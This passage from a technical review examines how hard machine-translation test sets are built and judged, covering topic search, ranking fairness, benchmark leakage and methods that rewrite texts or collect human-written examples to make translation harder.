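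### Law is hard in one test and easy in another

Law supplied all five of the hardest searched topics, but on HardMTBench it is one of the easiest domains. These are the average scores of the 22 systems over both directions, next to the difficulty that Gemini had predicted while building the test:

| Domain | Average quality | Predicted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 92.0 | 66.1 |
| Law | 91.9 | 67.9 |
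| Healthcare | 90.6 | 67.0 |
| Education | 90.3 | 57.0 |
| News | 89.3 | 65.6 |
| Military | 88.0 | 59.8 |
| Science and technology | 87.7 | 71.1 |
| Sports | 87.4 | 53.4 |
| Books and papers | 86.7 | 70.2 |
| Gaming | 85.3 | 60.3 |
| Media | 82.8 | 59.6 |
| History | 75.7 | 78.6 |

Gemini predicted that law would be the fourth-hardest of the 12 domains, but it was the second-easiest. Sports and media, which Gemini predicted would be fairly easy, were harder than law, finance and healthcare. Gemini's prediction for history was right, but the rank correlation between predicted and measured difficulty across all 12 domains is only 0.04. Twelve domains is a small sample, and Li and colleagues had already removed the easier texts from each, which makes the remaining differences harder to predict. Still, the result is consistent with the poor performance of language models in the tests by Proietti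 and colleagues, and it supports measuring difficulty by running the systems.

The two findings about law don't necessarily conflict. HardMTBench reports an average over 833 legal texts, while the search results cover only the five most extreme of perhaps 640 legal topics. Translation systems could handle most legal writing well and still fail on a few distinctions.

Many of the searched texts define concepts from American law, such as future interests or removal to a federal court, that have no close equivalent in Czech or German law, so a translator has to invent or borrow a term. The HardMTBench texts average about 120 English tokens, which gives a system more context for choosing the right term and makes each wrong term count for less.

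The scoring model may also have rated translations too highly on HardMTBench. Law averaged 91.9 for quality, but the systems used the expected translation for only 58.6% of the legal terms. That measure is strict, because it counts a correct synonym as a miss, and most other domains scored even lower on it. But if a fair number of the misses in law were real errors, the scoring model failed to detect them, and law is harder than its average quality score suggests.

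Xu and colleagues could partly settle this with their existing scores by comparing the average difficulty of all their legal topics with the averages for science, business, education and culture. If law were no harder than the other four, the search would have found only a handful of awkward legal distinctions. A clearly higher average for law would mean that legal texts in general are harder for these systems, at least when they translate from English and Gemini 2.5 Pro is the judge.

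## Whether a searched test set ranks models well and fairly

People use translation benchmarks mainly to decide which of several systems is best. A harder test set helps with this only if it widens the gaps between the systems or makes their ranking more reliable.

### Difficulty and discrimination

A text can be too hard to be useful, as these invented scores for three systems show:

| Text | System A | System B | System C | Difficulty | Gap between best and worst |
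|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report | 98 | 98 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| Definition of a jail | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Untranslatable pun | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 |

The weather report and the pun both leave the three systems tied, so neither helps to rank them. But a search for difficulty would select the pun over the definition, because it uses only the average score. If half of a test set were puns like this and half were definitions, the gap between A and C would fall from 40 points to 20.

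Item response theory, a method from exam design, treats difficulty and discrimination as separate properties. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, apply it to translation. They model the score of system $m$ on text $x$ as

$$\frac{c_x}{1 + e^{-a_x(\theta_m - b_x)}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the system's ability, $b_x$ the text's difficulty, $a_x$ how sharply the text discriminates, and $c_x$ the highest achievable score.

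A text separates two systems best when its difficulty is between their abilities. For example, with $a_x = 2$ and $c_x = 1$, systems with abilities of 1.0 and 1.5 have expected scores of 0.38 and 0.62 on a text with a difficulty of 1.25. Both expected scores are below 0.01 at a difficulty of 4 and above 0.99 at −1.5.

The searched translation topics are probably not too hard to rank systems with, since the average score on the ten hardest is still about 75, which leaves plenty of room for systems to differ. The risk is greater in question answering, where each answer is either right or wrong. If all three versions of Gemini fail every question in a domain, that domain has the maximum difficulty of 100 and the search would rank it first, even though its questions can't show which version is best.

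This happens often with hard tasks in other fields. Saban's data includes 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model failed. All the leading models failed the same 836 of these, so only the other 417, a third of the total, showed a difference between the models.

Rankings are also less stable when scores are close together. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 language models as judges. On one benchmark, MT-Bench, all 21 scored within 13.5 points of each other, and neighbours in the ranking were 0.6 points apart on average. On another, JudgeBench, the same models' scores spanned 60.4 points.

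### How well hard subsets rank systems

In the 2025 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues compare hard texts from the search with random texts and with texts on which the systems' scores varied most. They use four measures:

- the average difficulty of the texts
- the average score gap between systems that are next to each other in the ranking
- the statistical significance of those gaps
- how closely the ranking matches the one on the whole set of texts

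The hard texts did better than random ones throughout, while the high-variance texts did well on some measures but not others.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The first measure was bound to favour the hard texts, because the search chose them for their difficulty. The results also depend entirely on automatic scores, so they don't show that people would rank the systems the same way. And if the test covered only the three systems from the search, there were just six possible rankings, so it would be easy to match the full ranking.

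Xu and colleagues cite a study by Zouhar, Cui and Sachan as earlier evidence that hard texts are an efficient way to rank systems. The study was about which texts organisers should send to human raters when they can't afford to have everything rated. Zouhar and colleagues used nine language pairs from WMT 2023 and chose 5% to 50% of each test set.

Zouhar and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy to grade a subset. For each pair of systems, they computed a p-value for the claim that one is better than the other, first on the subset and then on the full set. The pair's score is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values. For example, if the p-value is 0.30 on the subset and 0.02 on the full set, the pair scores 0.72. The score therefore reflects how closely the subset matches the full set in confidence as well as in order.

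The table shows how much data each method needed to match random selection. In the middle column, the method could use the outputs of the systems being ranked. In the last column, it had only the source texts and a predictor trained on earlier WMT data.

| Texts chosen for | Data needed, with outputs | Data needed, source texts only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | 100% | 100% |
| Difficulty | 85.0% | 106.9% |
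| Variance between systems | 81.0% | 97.2% |
| Agreement with the overall ranking | 71.4% | 90.1% |
| Diversity of the translations | 76.8% | 78.7% |

Choosing hard texts saved 15% of the data when the systems' outputs were available, less than the other three methods did. Without the outputs, it did worse than choosing at random. Hard texts also tended to take human raters longer, so the saving would be smaller if organisers counted hours instead of texts. Zouhar and colleagues advise against selecting texts by average difficulty.

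Selecting by difficulty did much better in one test, which selected whole documents by their average scores. Its accuracy was 90.5%, the highest of the five methods tested, compared with 87.2% for random selection. A topic search also averages over many texts, so this result may be more relevant to it than the results for single texts.

But in that test, the systems being ranked were also used to choose the documents. A published test set also has to rank systems that played no part in the search. In the closest test of this, Zouhar and colleagues chose texts using four systems and ranked the others. Selecting by difficulty scored 92.0% and random selection 91.8%, so the advantage of difficulty almost disappeared. Selecting by variance scored 92.5%, but random selection had a margin of error of 0.9 points, so this isn't a clear improvement either.

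All these tests measure how well a subset reproduces the ranking on a complete WMT test set. A searched set meant to compare systems on specialised terms doesn't have to reproduce that ranking. It would need to predict human rankings on new specialised texts, which neither study checked.

### Do hard topics stay hard for other languages and systems?

Xu and colleagues took the ten hardest topics for each language and looked up their ranks among the roughly 3,200 topics in each of the other languages. The table gives the average ranks. If the same ten topics were hardest in both languages, their average rank would be 5.5, while ten random topics would average about 1,600.

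| Ten hardest topics for | Rank in Czech | Rank in Chinese | Rank in German | Rank in Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 5.5 | 82.5 | 47.4 | 55.9 |
| Chinese | 190.3 | 5.5 | 313.7 | 100.0 |
| German | 136.3 | 345.4 | 5.5 | 108.8 |
| Ukrainian | 20.5 | 37.6 | 63.5 | 5.5 |

They did the same for the three translation systems:

| Ten hardest topics for | Rank for Gemini | Rank for Gemma | Rank for Google Translate |
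|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.5 | 30.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemma | 48.4 | 5.5 | 47.3 |
| Google Translate | 16.8 | 20.9 | 5.5 |

The 2025 text concludes that the hardest topics depend on the language and the system, but its caption for these tables says that difficult topics are mostly difficult across languages and systems. The 2026 revision emphasises this shared difficulty.

Both descriptions fit. Even the worst result, an average rank of 345, is in the hardest 11% of topics, so difficulty clearly carries over between languages to some extent. But a search for the ten hardest Chinese topics would miss most topics with ranks around 345. An evaluator can therefore reuse a list from another language to get hard texts, but needs a new search to find the hardest ones.

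The ranks also allow a rough estimate of how much difficulty carries over between languages. If topic difficulties in two languages are normally distributed with a correlation of $\rho$, the ten hardest topics in one language should be $\rho$ times as far above average difficulty in the other, measured in standard deviations. The German list's average rank of 345 in Chinese corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54, so its topics would be about half as far above average in Chinese as in German. The Ukrainian list's average rank of 20.5 in Czech corresponds to about 0.90, or nine tenths as far.

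These estimates are imprecise because each average covers only ten topics, so a single topic at rank 1,000 adds 100 to it. This may explain the difference between the Czech list's average rank in German (47.4) and the German list's average rank in Czech (136.3). Median ranks would be less sensitive to one unusual topic.

Topic difficulty may also carry over between languages less than it appears to. Every language used the same 25 texts per topic, so a topic whose texts happened to be unusually hard would look hard in all four languages. Gemini scored all the translations, so some of its scoring errors would also be shared across languages.

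*Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025) reports similar results for texts that a language model wrote to be hard to translate into a chosen language. When translated into German, texts written to be hard for German averaged 59.4 for quality, while those written for Czech, Chinese or Vietnamese averaged between 71.5 and 74.4. These results show that difficulty depends partly on the target language, although the paper argues that it is mostly a property of the source text.

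Hard topics carry over better between systems than between languages. The average ranks for systems correspond to correlations of about 0.83 to 0.95. Gemini's ten hardest topics have an average rank of 10.3 for Google Translate, so at least four of them must also be among Google Translate's ten hardest.

However, Google makes all three systems. Gemini and Google Translate may fail on the same topics because they share training data or methods. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the topics are equally hard for systems from other companies.

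### How a search can penalise the systems it uses

A search for topics on which particular systems fail finds some that are hard for nearly every system and others that are hard mainly for the systems in the search. The second kind unfairly lowers those systems' scores relative to systems left out of the search, because the search did not target the outside systems' own weak spots.

To estimate the size of this penalty, suppose every system has the same average quality. Topic difficulties have a standard deviation of 5 points for each system and a correlation of 0.8 between systems, and the ten selected topics stand out by 3 standard deviations. The difference between systems inside and outside the search then depends on how many systems the search uses:

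| Systems in the search | Rise in difficulty, systems inside | Rise in difficulty, systems outside | Penalty for being inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 0.3 |

A penalty of one point is small compared with the difficulty of the topics, but the ten best Chinese-to-English systems on HardMTBench scored within 1.8 points of each other. The penalty could be larger if the systems used in the search resemble each other. It rises to 3.6 points if three such systems have a correlation of 0.9 with each other but only 0.7 with an outside system. Google's systems could therefore look worse than equally good competitors on a test set that Google's researchers built.

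Testing on fresh texts removes the part of the penalty caused by one-off errors, but not the part caused by a lasting weakness on a topic, which the table describes.

Researchers were studying this problem well before the topic search. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues tested AFLite, a method that removes easy items from a dataset. It takes one model, the adversary, and trains many simple classifiers on that model's internal representations of the items. It then removes the items most of the classifiers get right and repeats the process on the rest.

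Phang and colleagues ran AFLite with 18 adversaries on four datasets of language inference and common-sense questions. Stronger adversaries produced harder test sets for almost all models. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary.

The rankings became much less reliable. All the models scored within about ten points of each other, not far above chance, and their order changed with the adversary. A model tended to drop several places when the same pretrained model had served as the adversary, and none rose. The filtered sets contained more items on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparison depended more on items with doubtful answers.

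A topic search should be less vulnerable to these problems because it selects topics by averages over many texts and several systems, whereas AFLite selects single items with one model. The scores on the searched topics are also far above their minimum. But Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a finished set's difficulty with the adversary models used to build it, which Xu and colleagues do when they compare their topics with WMT and FLORES. For systems outside the search, the topics probably exceed those benchmarks in difficulty by less than reported.

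*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) isolates the effect more precisely for benchmarks that keep only the questions that few models on a panel can answer. It compares a model's score on the questions kept when it is on the panel with its score on those kept when an outside model takes its place. If the same answers are used for selecting questions and for scoring, the model never scores higher when it is on the panel, because its correct answers help to remove questions and its wrong answers help to keep them.

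*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark for medical safety, takes a simpler approach, comparing 15 models from the five families used for filtering with three general-purpose models from other families. Two of the five families had elevated safety scores, which the paper attributes to their strong safety training. That may be right, but comparing different models can't separate the effect of filtering from real differences in safety. Li's method avoids this problem by scoring the same model on two versions of the benchmark.

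WMT25 also has this problem to some degree. Its organisers used a difficulty predictor trained on human ratings of earlier systems, and Zouhar, Cui and Sachan point out that such a predictor can put those systems at a disadvantage. The effect is probably small, since the ratings cover many systems and the newest competitors weren't among them.

### Making the comparison fairer

The simplest remedy is to search with more systems, from different companies and of different types. Phang and colleagues similarly suggest using a group of varied adversaries for AFLite instead of one. In the example above, going from three systems to ten reduces the penalty from 1.1 points to 0.3. It also makes each draw more expensive, because the judge has to score every additional translation. With four languages, judging one text would cost about 25 cents for ten systems, compared with 7.6 cents for three.

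Another option is to search only with systems that won't be ranked, such as last year's models, so that no competitor is used to choose the test examples. This works less well if some competitors are direct successors to those models and have inherited their weaknesses. Some of the topics found may also no longer be hard for the newer systems.

Evaluators can also measure the penalty by leaving out one system at a time. Saban tests failure categories this way, building them from 17 models and checking them on the eighteenth. Xu and colleagues could run the search on the stored scores of Gemma and Google Translate only, then see how Gemini scores on the selected topics. If those topics are much easier for Gemini than the ones from the full search, the penalty is large. This test needs no new translations, but it can't show how systems from other companies would do.

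The bandit algorithm works with any score, so it could instead search for topics on which systems differ most, rather than those with the lowest average quality. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan recommend selecting by variance when only some of the competing systems' outputs are available. But the topics that best separate three Google systems may not separate other systems, so this search would also need a varied group of systems.

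### Comparing scores over the years

FLORES is the best of the three types of test for tracking progress because its texts stay the same. With the same scoring method, a higher score from a newer system means better translations of those texts. WMT doesn't allow this comparison because its test set changes every year, and a searched set would also change whenever someone repeated the search. If the best score fell from 80 to 76 between two searches, the systems might be worse, or the second search might have found harder topics.

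Testing new systems on last year's searched set would exaggerate their progress, because the search chose topics on which last year's systems were unusually weak. In the example with three systems, a new system that was no better overall would score 1.1 points higher than the old ones, just because it wasn't in the search. A fixed set of random texts, scored every year alongside the searched set, would give a fairer measure of progress.

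A searched set also covers a narrower range of subjects. The five hardest topics are all about law, so a ranking on them would mostly show which system handles legal terms best. An evaluator could instead take the two hardest topics from each of the five broad subjects. This set would be easier on average, but the ranking would not depend on a single field.

### Leakage, references and repeatability

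Public benchmarks can end up in training data, which can change rankings. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test items in four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and recalculated their averages over 20 benchmark entries with no credit for leaked items. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.2 to 68.6, from first place to last, while two others lost less than two points.

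These scores are probably too low for the models with many leaked items, since those models could have solved some of the items without having seen them. The benchmarks covered programming, mathematics, science and general knowledge rather than translation, but FLORES items could leak too because the translations are published.

A new searched set has the advantage that there are usually no published translations of its English texts for a model to memorise, although the texts themselves come from the web and may be in the training data. This advantage is smaller in question answering, because the web page that supplied a question also contains the answer.

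Publishing the set removes some of this protection. Xu and colleagues planned to release their topics and code, which would let developers train on topics such as leasehold estates. The developers' systems might then translate those topics better, but their scores would no longer show how well they handle specialised terms in general. An evaluator could keep the topics private, or publish them and run a new search for each evaluation.

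*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) rewrites texts to make them harder to translate. Like a topic search, it must work without human references. It measures success with several translation models, human ratings and automatic metrics other than the difficulty predictor that guided the rewriting, because reusing that predictor would be circular.

Evaluators could commission reference translations after the search. A set of 250 texts of about 31 words each comes to roughly 31,000 words across four languages. At an assumed price of 15 cents a word, the references would cost about $4,700, more than nine times as much as the search. They would be especially useful for legal terms, where the automatic judge may be unreliable.

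The search is hard to repeat exactly because Google's results change, web pages disappear, companies update their models, and another run could generate a different list of topics. If the evaluator saves the texts, the translations and the judge's scores, other researchers can still check the results and test new systems on the same texts.

### Why the average score doesn't measure everyday quality

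A system's score on the searched topics doesn't measure its average quality in normal use, because the search chose texts that systems translate badly. Even within WMT 2023, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan found that the average score on the hardest texts differed from the full-set average by 0.055, compared with 0.008 for random texts.

The ranking can differ too. Suppose hard legal topics make up 1% of everyday translations. System A scores 80 on them and 91 on everything else, while system B scores 70 and 92. A is ten points ahead on the searched set. B is better in everyday use, averaging 91.8 to A's 90.9, though A is still the better choice for a law firm.

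The ranking would always be the same if every hard text lowered all systems' scores by the same amount. Zouhar and colleagues make an assumption of this kind in their work on allocating human ratings. They model a score as

$$r_{x,m} = q_m + d_x + \varepsilon_{x,m},$$

where $q_m$ is the system's quality, $d_x$ the effect of the text's difficulty and $\varepsilon_{x,m}$ random noise. Under this model, two systems have the same expected gap on every text, so a searched set would be perfectly fair. It would also separate the systems no better than an easy set with the same amount of noise. The model is useful for filling in missing ratings, but it can't correct for a system that is unusually weak on legal terms.

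Reweighting can correct the average in some cases. If $w_t$ is the share of everyday texts that belong to topic $t$, and $q_t$ is a system's average quality on that topic, its everyday quality is

$$\sum_t w_t\,q_t.$$

Ranking models for everyday use requires scores for all the topics that matter in that use. A test set with ten topics has no scores for the others, and no choice of weights can make up for the missing scores.

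But some of the data from the search could be used to rank systems fairly. Epsilon-greedy picks new topics at random, without looking at scores, so the first texts from each topic form an unbiased sample. By draw 4,500, there are about 3,150 of these. Each system's average score on them would estimate its quality across the whole topic list, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points if scores vary as in the earlier examples. The later draws must be left out because they come from topics that already looked hard.

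This gives an evaluator a second, more ordinary ranking without extra work. To estimate everyday quality from it, the evaluator would still need to know what people translate. A company with a translation service could estimate the shares $w_t$ by sorting a sample of its users' texts into topics. Without these shares, the average gives law about the same weight as science or business.

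## Other ways to obtain hard tests on a limited budget

A topic search with 4,500 draws costs about $500 and returns ten topics. A test set with 25 texts from each topic therefore costs about $2 per text, including scoring with three systems in four languages. More texts from the same topics cost about 9 cents each because the search is already paid for. Other methods get hard examples by looking near earlier failures, changing a text until systems mistranslate it, or asking people to write them.

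### Searching near known errors

Stochastic error ascent looks for facts that a language model gets wrong. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, used it to search 28.8 million paragraphs of the English Wikipedia. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions from a paragraph and rephrases them, so that a failure doesn't depend on one wording. The paragraph's error rate is the share of 25 such questions that the tested model gets wrong. The search then works like this:

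1. Test the model on 40 random paragraphs from 13 broad categories.
2. Keep the paragraphs with an error rate above 50% as "source errors".
3. For each source error, find the 50 paragraphs with the most similar embeddings.
4. Test the model on 40 of these, picked at random, and add any new paragraphs with high error rates to the source errors.
5. Drop a source error if the paragraphs it led to have an average error rate below 50%, then repeat from step 3.

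Each step is a batch of 1,000 questions, so a budget of 20,000 calls to the tested model allows about 20 steps. These cover 800 paragraphs, or one in 36,000. Topic search instead takes a single text from nearly every topic.

Such thin coverage can only work if a model that fails on one paragraph also tends to fail on similar ones. Xu and colleagues made the same assumption about topics with shared keywords in their contextual bandit, and it didn't help. The assumption seems to hold better for Song and colleagues' search, which became less effective when they replaced the similarity step with random selection. A model that gets one fact about an obscure river wrong will probably get others about it wrong too, whereas a translation error can depend on a single word.

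Eight models answered 38% of the questions incorrectly on average, or about one error per 2.6 questions. With AutoBencher, an earlier method that also builds hard questions from Wikipedia, the error rate was 30% and each error cost nine times as much to find. Five students checked 1,000 of the questions against their source paragraphs and found every reference answer correct.

The paper also reports that its method found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, in which a language model invents its own test tasks. This figure is less informative because it compares high-error paragraphs found by the paper's method with failed tasks found by Automated Capability Discovery.

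The main weakness is that the search never explores at random after the first batch. If a model is bad at a subject that none of the first 40 paragraphs resembles, the search may never find that subject. The search is a good way to collect many errors on a small budget, but not to find the worst subjects in Wikipedia.

### Growing a tree of questions

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also builds on earlier failures, but it keeps part of its budget for new subjects. It starts with questions from existing benchmarks and grows a tree in which each new question is a child of an older one. A "micro" step makes a small change to a question, such as swapping one person for another. A "macro" step asks for a question on a subject unlike those already covered. A language model writes the questions and can use web search and Python to check the answers.

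The arms are the questions already in the tree, and drawing from one means generating a new question from it. To choose among the children of question $u$, the search gives each child $v$ the score

$$\hat p(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}},$$

where $N$ counts the questions generated by way of that node, $\hat p(v)$ is the share of those under $v$ that the model failed, and $\beta$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose $N(u)$ is 20 and $\beta$ is 0.5. A child with 6 failures in 10 questions scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87, and a child with 1 failure in 2 scores 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11. The search picks the less-tested child, even though its failure rate is lower.

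This is an upper-confidence-bound rule, which starts too slowly when choosing among 3,200 topics. It works here because each question can have only a limited number of children, so the search never compares thousands of options at once.

Only the micro steps assume that similar inputs fail together. These steps used 18% to 73% of the budget, depending on the model and benchmark. Questions deeper in the tree had higher failure rates on four of the five benchmarks, which suggests that following up on failures finds more of them.

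DeepSeek-V3.2 got 36–46% of the questions wrong, depending on the benchmark, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, got 71–90% wrong. With the same small model, AutoDetect, an earlier automated method, reached an error rate of only 38–67%.

Huang and colleagues then group the failures into "failure modes" by clustering them on both the question and a description of the mistake, because clustering on the question alone tends to sort failures by subject. Saban's results with pass/fail patterns also suggested this. For DeepSeek, the search produced 10 clusters, compared with 4 from the existing benchmarks. But for the five models with published figures, 32% to 51% of failures didn't fit into any cluster, so many of these may be isolated mistakes.

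With GPT-5.2 as the generator, a question costs 5 to 10 cents on average, or roughly 12 to 24 cents per failure for a model that fails 40% of them. However, the evaluator is no longer testing on real text, and the method works only for questions whose answers can be checked, which is a problem for translation because it rarely has a single correct answer.

### Choosing failures to train on

A bandit can also choose which failures a model should learn from. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) apply this to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model writes new sentence pairs, and the method keeps a pair if the current model gets it wrong and all three judge models agree with the intended label. It then clusters the pairs it kept.

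Each cluster is an arm. A small neural network takes statistics such as the cluster's size, the model's uncertainty and how new the failures are as input, and outputs the probability of selecting that cluster. The selected clusters share the budget in proportion to their size. With a budget of 1,000 examples, for instance, clusters of 300 and 500 failures would supply 375 and 625 examples, so some failures would be repeated.

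The reward is the model's improvement on validation data after training on the selected examples, minus penalties for forgetting and for the amount of data used. Each reward therefore requires a round of training instead of one scored text, and the arms change each round because the retrained model makes different mistakes. The method depends heavily on similar inputs failing together, since training on a sample from a cluster has to fix the model's errors on the rest of it.

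The accuracy of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on one standard dataset and from 54.7% to 72.0% on another. However, this method is for improving a model and doesn't produce a test set. It also doesn't reward difficulty itself, since a cluster that the model always fails but can't learn from would get no reward.

### Revising a text until a system fails

Topic search can find hard texts only if they are already on the web. MT-breaker, the method from *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, instead makes ordinary texts harder. Its design is based on watching seven translation researchers and practitioners look for weaknesses in a system. All seven at some point edited text from the internet, and six usually kept changing an input after finding a small error.

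MT-breaker automates this. The target system translates a text, and a language model uses the text and its translation to write a harder version. After ten rounds, automatic metrics score every version, and the method keeps the one with the worst translation. In one example, a post about practising "stalls and slow flight" became one about "stalls and spins, and then some unusual attitudes", where "attitude" means the angle of the aircraft.

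The researchers started from 100 English texts from WMT24 and used four Google translation systems and five target languages. They also had the language model write texts from scratch. This table gives the average difficulty on two metrics, GEMBA-style scoring and MetricX, along with a language model's ratings of the texts:

| Texts | Difficulty | Naturalness (0–100) | Different topics |
|---|---|---|---|
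| Original WMT24 texts | 11.5 | 92.9 | 247 |
| Written from scratch, one attempt | 21.0 | 57.5 | 126 |
| Written from scratch, hardest of ten | 26.6 | 54.2 | 131 |
| MT-breaker, starting from WMT24 texts | 27.8 | 82.7 | 262 |
| MT-breaker, starting from nothing | 48.4 | 29.8 | 148 |

Starting from real texts more than doubles the difficulty and keeps the variety of the originals. Texts written from scratch are much harder but mostly unnatural, and they tend to repeat each other. For example, "It is what it is" appeared more than once.

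Showing the language model the scores during rewriting made the results worse. Without a starting text, difficulty fell from 48.4 to 37.4. The researchers think the model used most of its ten rounds on whichever version had the worst score so far, even when further rewriting of that version didn't help. A greedy search with no cap has the same problem.

Each text needs ten revisions and eleven scored translations. This costs roughly 14 cents per text for one system and one language, at Xu and colleagues' prices and assuming a revision costs about as much as a judgment. A small test set is cheap because it needs no initial search, but the cost per text doesn't fall as the set grows.

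About half or more of the added difficulty carries over to other systems. Revising texts against Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its quality score by 11.9 points, Google Translate's by 10.8 and that of OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.8. The o4-mini result is useful because it comes from another company's system, which the topic search experiments didn't include. The researchers also revised texts against all four Google systems at once and concluded that this made them harder for o4-mini, but in their results that is clearly true only for texts written from scratch without revision.

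When professional annotators scored Gemini's translations into Czech and German, the revised texts lowered their scores by 3 to 7 points, compared with 10 to 18 for the automatic metrics. For texts written from scratch, the annotators' scores fell by about 13 points and the metrics' by 30 to 45. Selection bias and judge errors would produce a gap like this, because MT-breaker keeps whichever of eleven versions has the worst automatic score.

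Professional human translations of the same texts scored about as low as Gemini's, so the texts may be hard for anyone to translate. Annotators marked some of the most contrived ones as untranslatable.

The researchers warn against using these texts to compare different systems, because each text targets one system's weaknesses. They suggest finding texts that make each system fail separately, then comparing the worst cases.

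### Swapping words and training a rewriter

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* describes a method that needs no translation system during the search. It uses Sentinel, the difficulty predictor that WMT25 used to filter its texts. Because Sentinel is a neural network, the algorithm can estimate how replacing each word would change the predicted difficulty. It keeps dozens of versions of a text, tries many single replacements in each, and continues with the best.

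This alone produces nonsense, so the stronger variant has a second phase that replaces words again until a language model assigns the text a high probability. A news sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report ended up as "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today," with almost nothing left of the original.

The average XCOMET score, where 1 is a perfect translation, fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Asking a language model to replace two words lowered it only to 0.86. The drop was similar for three quite different systems, at 0.13 for NLLB (an open model from Meta), 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.09 for TranslateGemma. This makes sense because the method doesn't target any one system.

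On a scale from 1 to 5, human ratings of grammar fell from 4.0 to 2.4 and of plausibility from 4.4 to 2.8. Ratings of translation quality fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, which is within the margins of error. The language model assigned the final texts about the same probability as the originals, so it was a poor substitute for human readers.

Making 700 texts, split evenly between two datasets, took about 204 hours of GPU time, or about 17 minutes per text. At an assumed $2 an hour, each text costs nearly 60 cents.

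Training a model to rewrite texts so that they are harder to translate avoids repeating the search for every text. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this with reinforcement learning in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*. The model writes several versions of the same text, and training makes the versions with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is mainly the drop in estimated translation quality, with smaller terms for grammar, length and staying close to the original meaning.

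On WMT25, the rewrites lowered the average COMET score from 0.63 to 0.48. The untrained model, given the same instructions, produced texts that were no harder than the originals. On WMT24, which wasn't in the training data, the rewrites lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.54.

The training used translations into Italian, but the effect also carried over to German. Ten German speakers rated the quality of translations into German, which fell from 56.5 to 41.3 out of 100. Naturalness fell by 7 points and grammar by less than 3. These texts read much better than those made by swapping words.

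The study's weakness is its choice of translation systems. Zogaj and colleagues trained against NLLB and an older open system, then tested the rewrites on the same two. The German translations also came from NLLB. Nobody knows yet whether the rewrites are hard for the best current systems.

Training for too long also ruins the texts. The model at step 2,000 wrote varied English, but by step 3,500 it was repeating phrases that reliably lowered the score, and the word pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times. The researchers had to watch for this and choose an earlier version.

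Another experiment used Sentinel as the reward. The resulting rewrites were the hardest by Sentinel's scores, but their translations scored 0.66 on COMET, slightly better than those of the originals. Sentinel did seem to work as a guide for swapping words, perhaps because the swaps also made the texts less grammatical, which can lower translation quality by itself. It is probably safer to use a source-only predictor to choose among real texts than as a target for rewriting them.

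### Examples written by people

The Last Translation Benchmark relies on people to find failures. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected the first version between May and September 2026. It has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, most of them short texts, with some images, audio and video.

A contributor writes a source text, a correct translation and one or more rules for checking other translations. Up to ten systems then translate the text, and a language model checks each translation against the rules. All but two of ten systems must break at least one rule, and the contributor's own translation must pass. Another contributor who knows both languages reviews the example and checks that an expert translator could get it right.

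One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Leading systems translated "nurses" into Czech as *sestry*, a feminine word, although the nurses must be men to hold that record. Under the rule, the checker rejects that word.

This table shows the results on a selection of 911 texts. Gemma 4 checked the rules, and it also scored the same translations in the usual way, without the rules:

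| Translator | Passes all rules | Score without rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 99.1% | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 83.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0% | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.7% | 80.4 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.8 |

Without the rules, the judge ranks four of these systems above the human translators. This is a problem for topic search, whose judge also works without rules.

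The systems can mostly produce a correct translation when the prompt includes the rules. When Zouhar and colleagues added them, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. The pass rate reached only 13.0% when the models had to write their own rules first, so for now people have to supply the rules.

The rules also determine what counts as important. In a sample of 317 examples, human raters who hadn't seen the rules scored the contributors' translations at 81.4 and Gemini's at 77.0. After seeing the rules, they scored them at 90.8 and 68.1. Many of the errors apparently didn't seem serious until someone pointed them out. A translation can also satisfy every rule and still be poor in other ways.

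The examples were also hard for systems that contributors never saw, which made up 19 of the 29 tested. The best of these, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed only about a fifth of the examples.

Each accepted example costs 12 cents in model calls, because contributors made about ten attempts per accepted example and each attempt needed ten translations and checks. This excludes labour. Contributors worked for free, and those with at least ten accepted examples were offered co-authorship. If writing and reviewing an example together took half an hour, at an assumed $30 an hour, the example would cost about $15, seven times as much as a text from a topic search.

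People also find different kinds of difficulty from those found by Xu and colleagues' search. The most common labels in the benchmark are metaphors, cultural references and words with several meanings, while the search mostly found errors in terminology and accuracy in specialised texts. The search covered only translation from English, whereas most of the human examples are translations into English.

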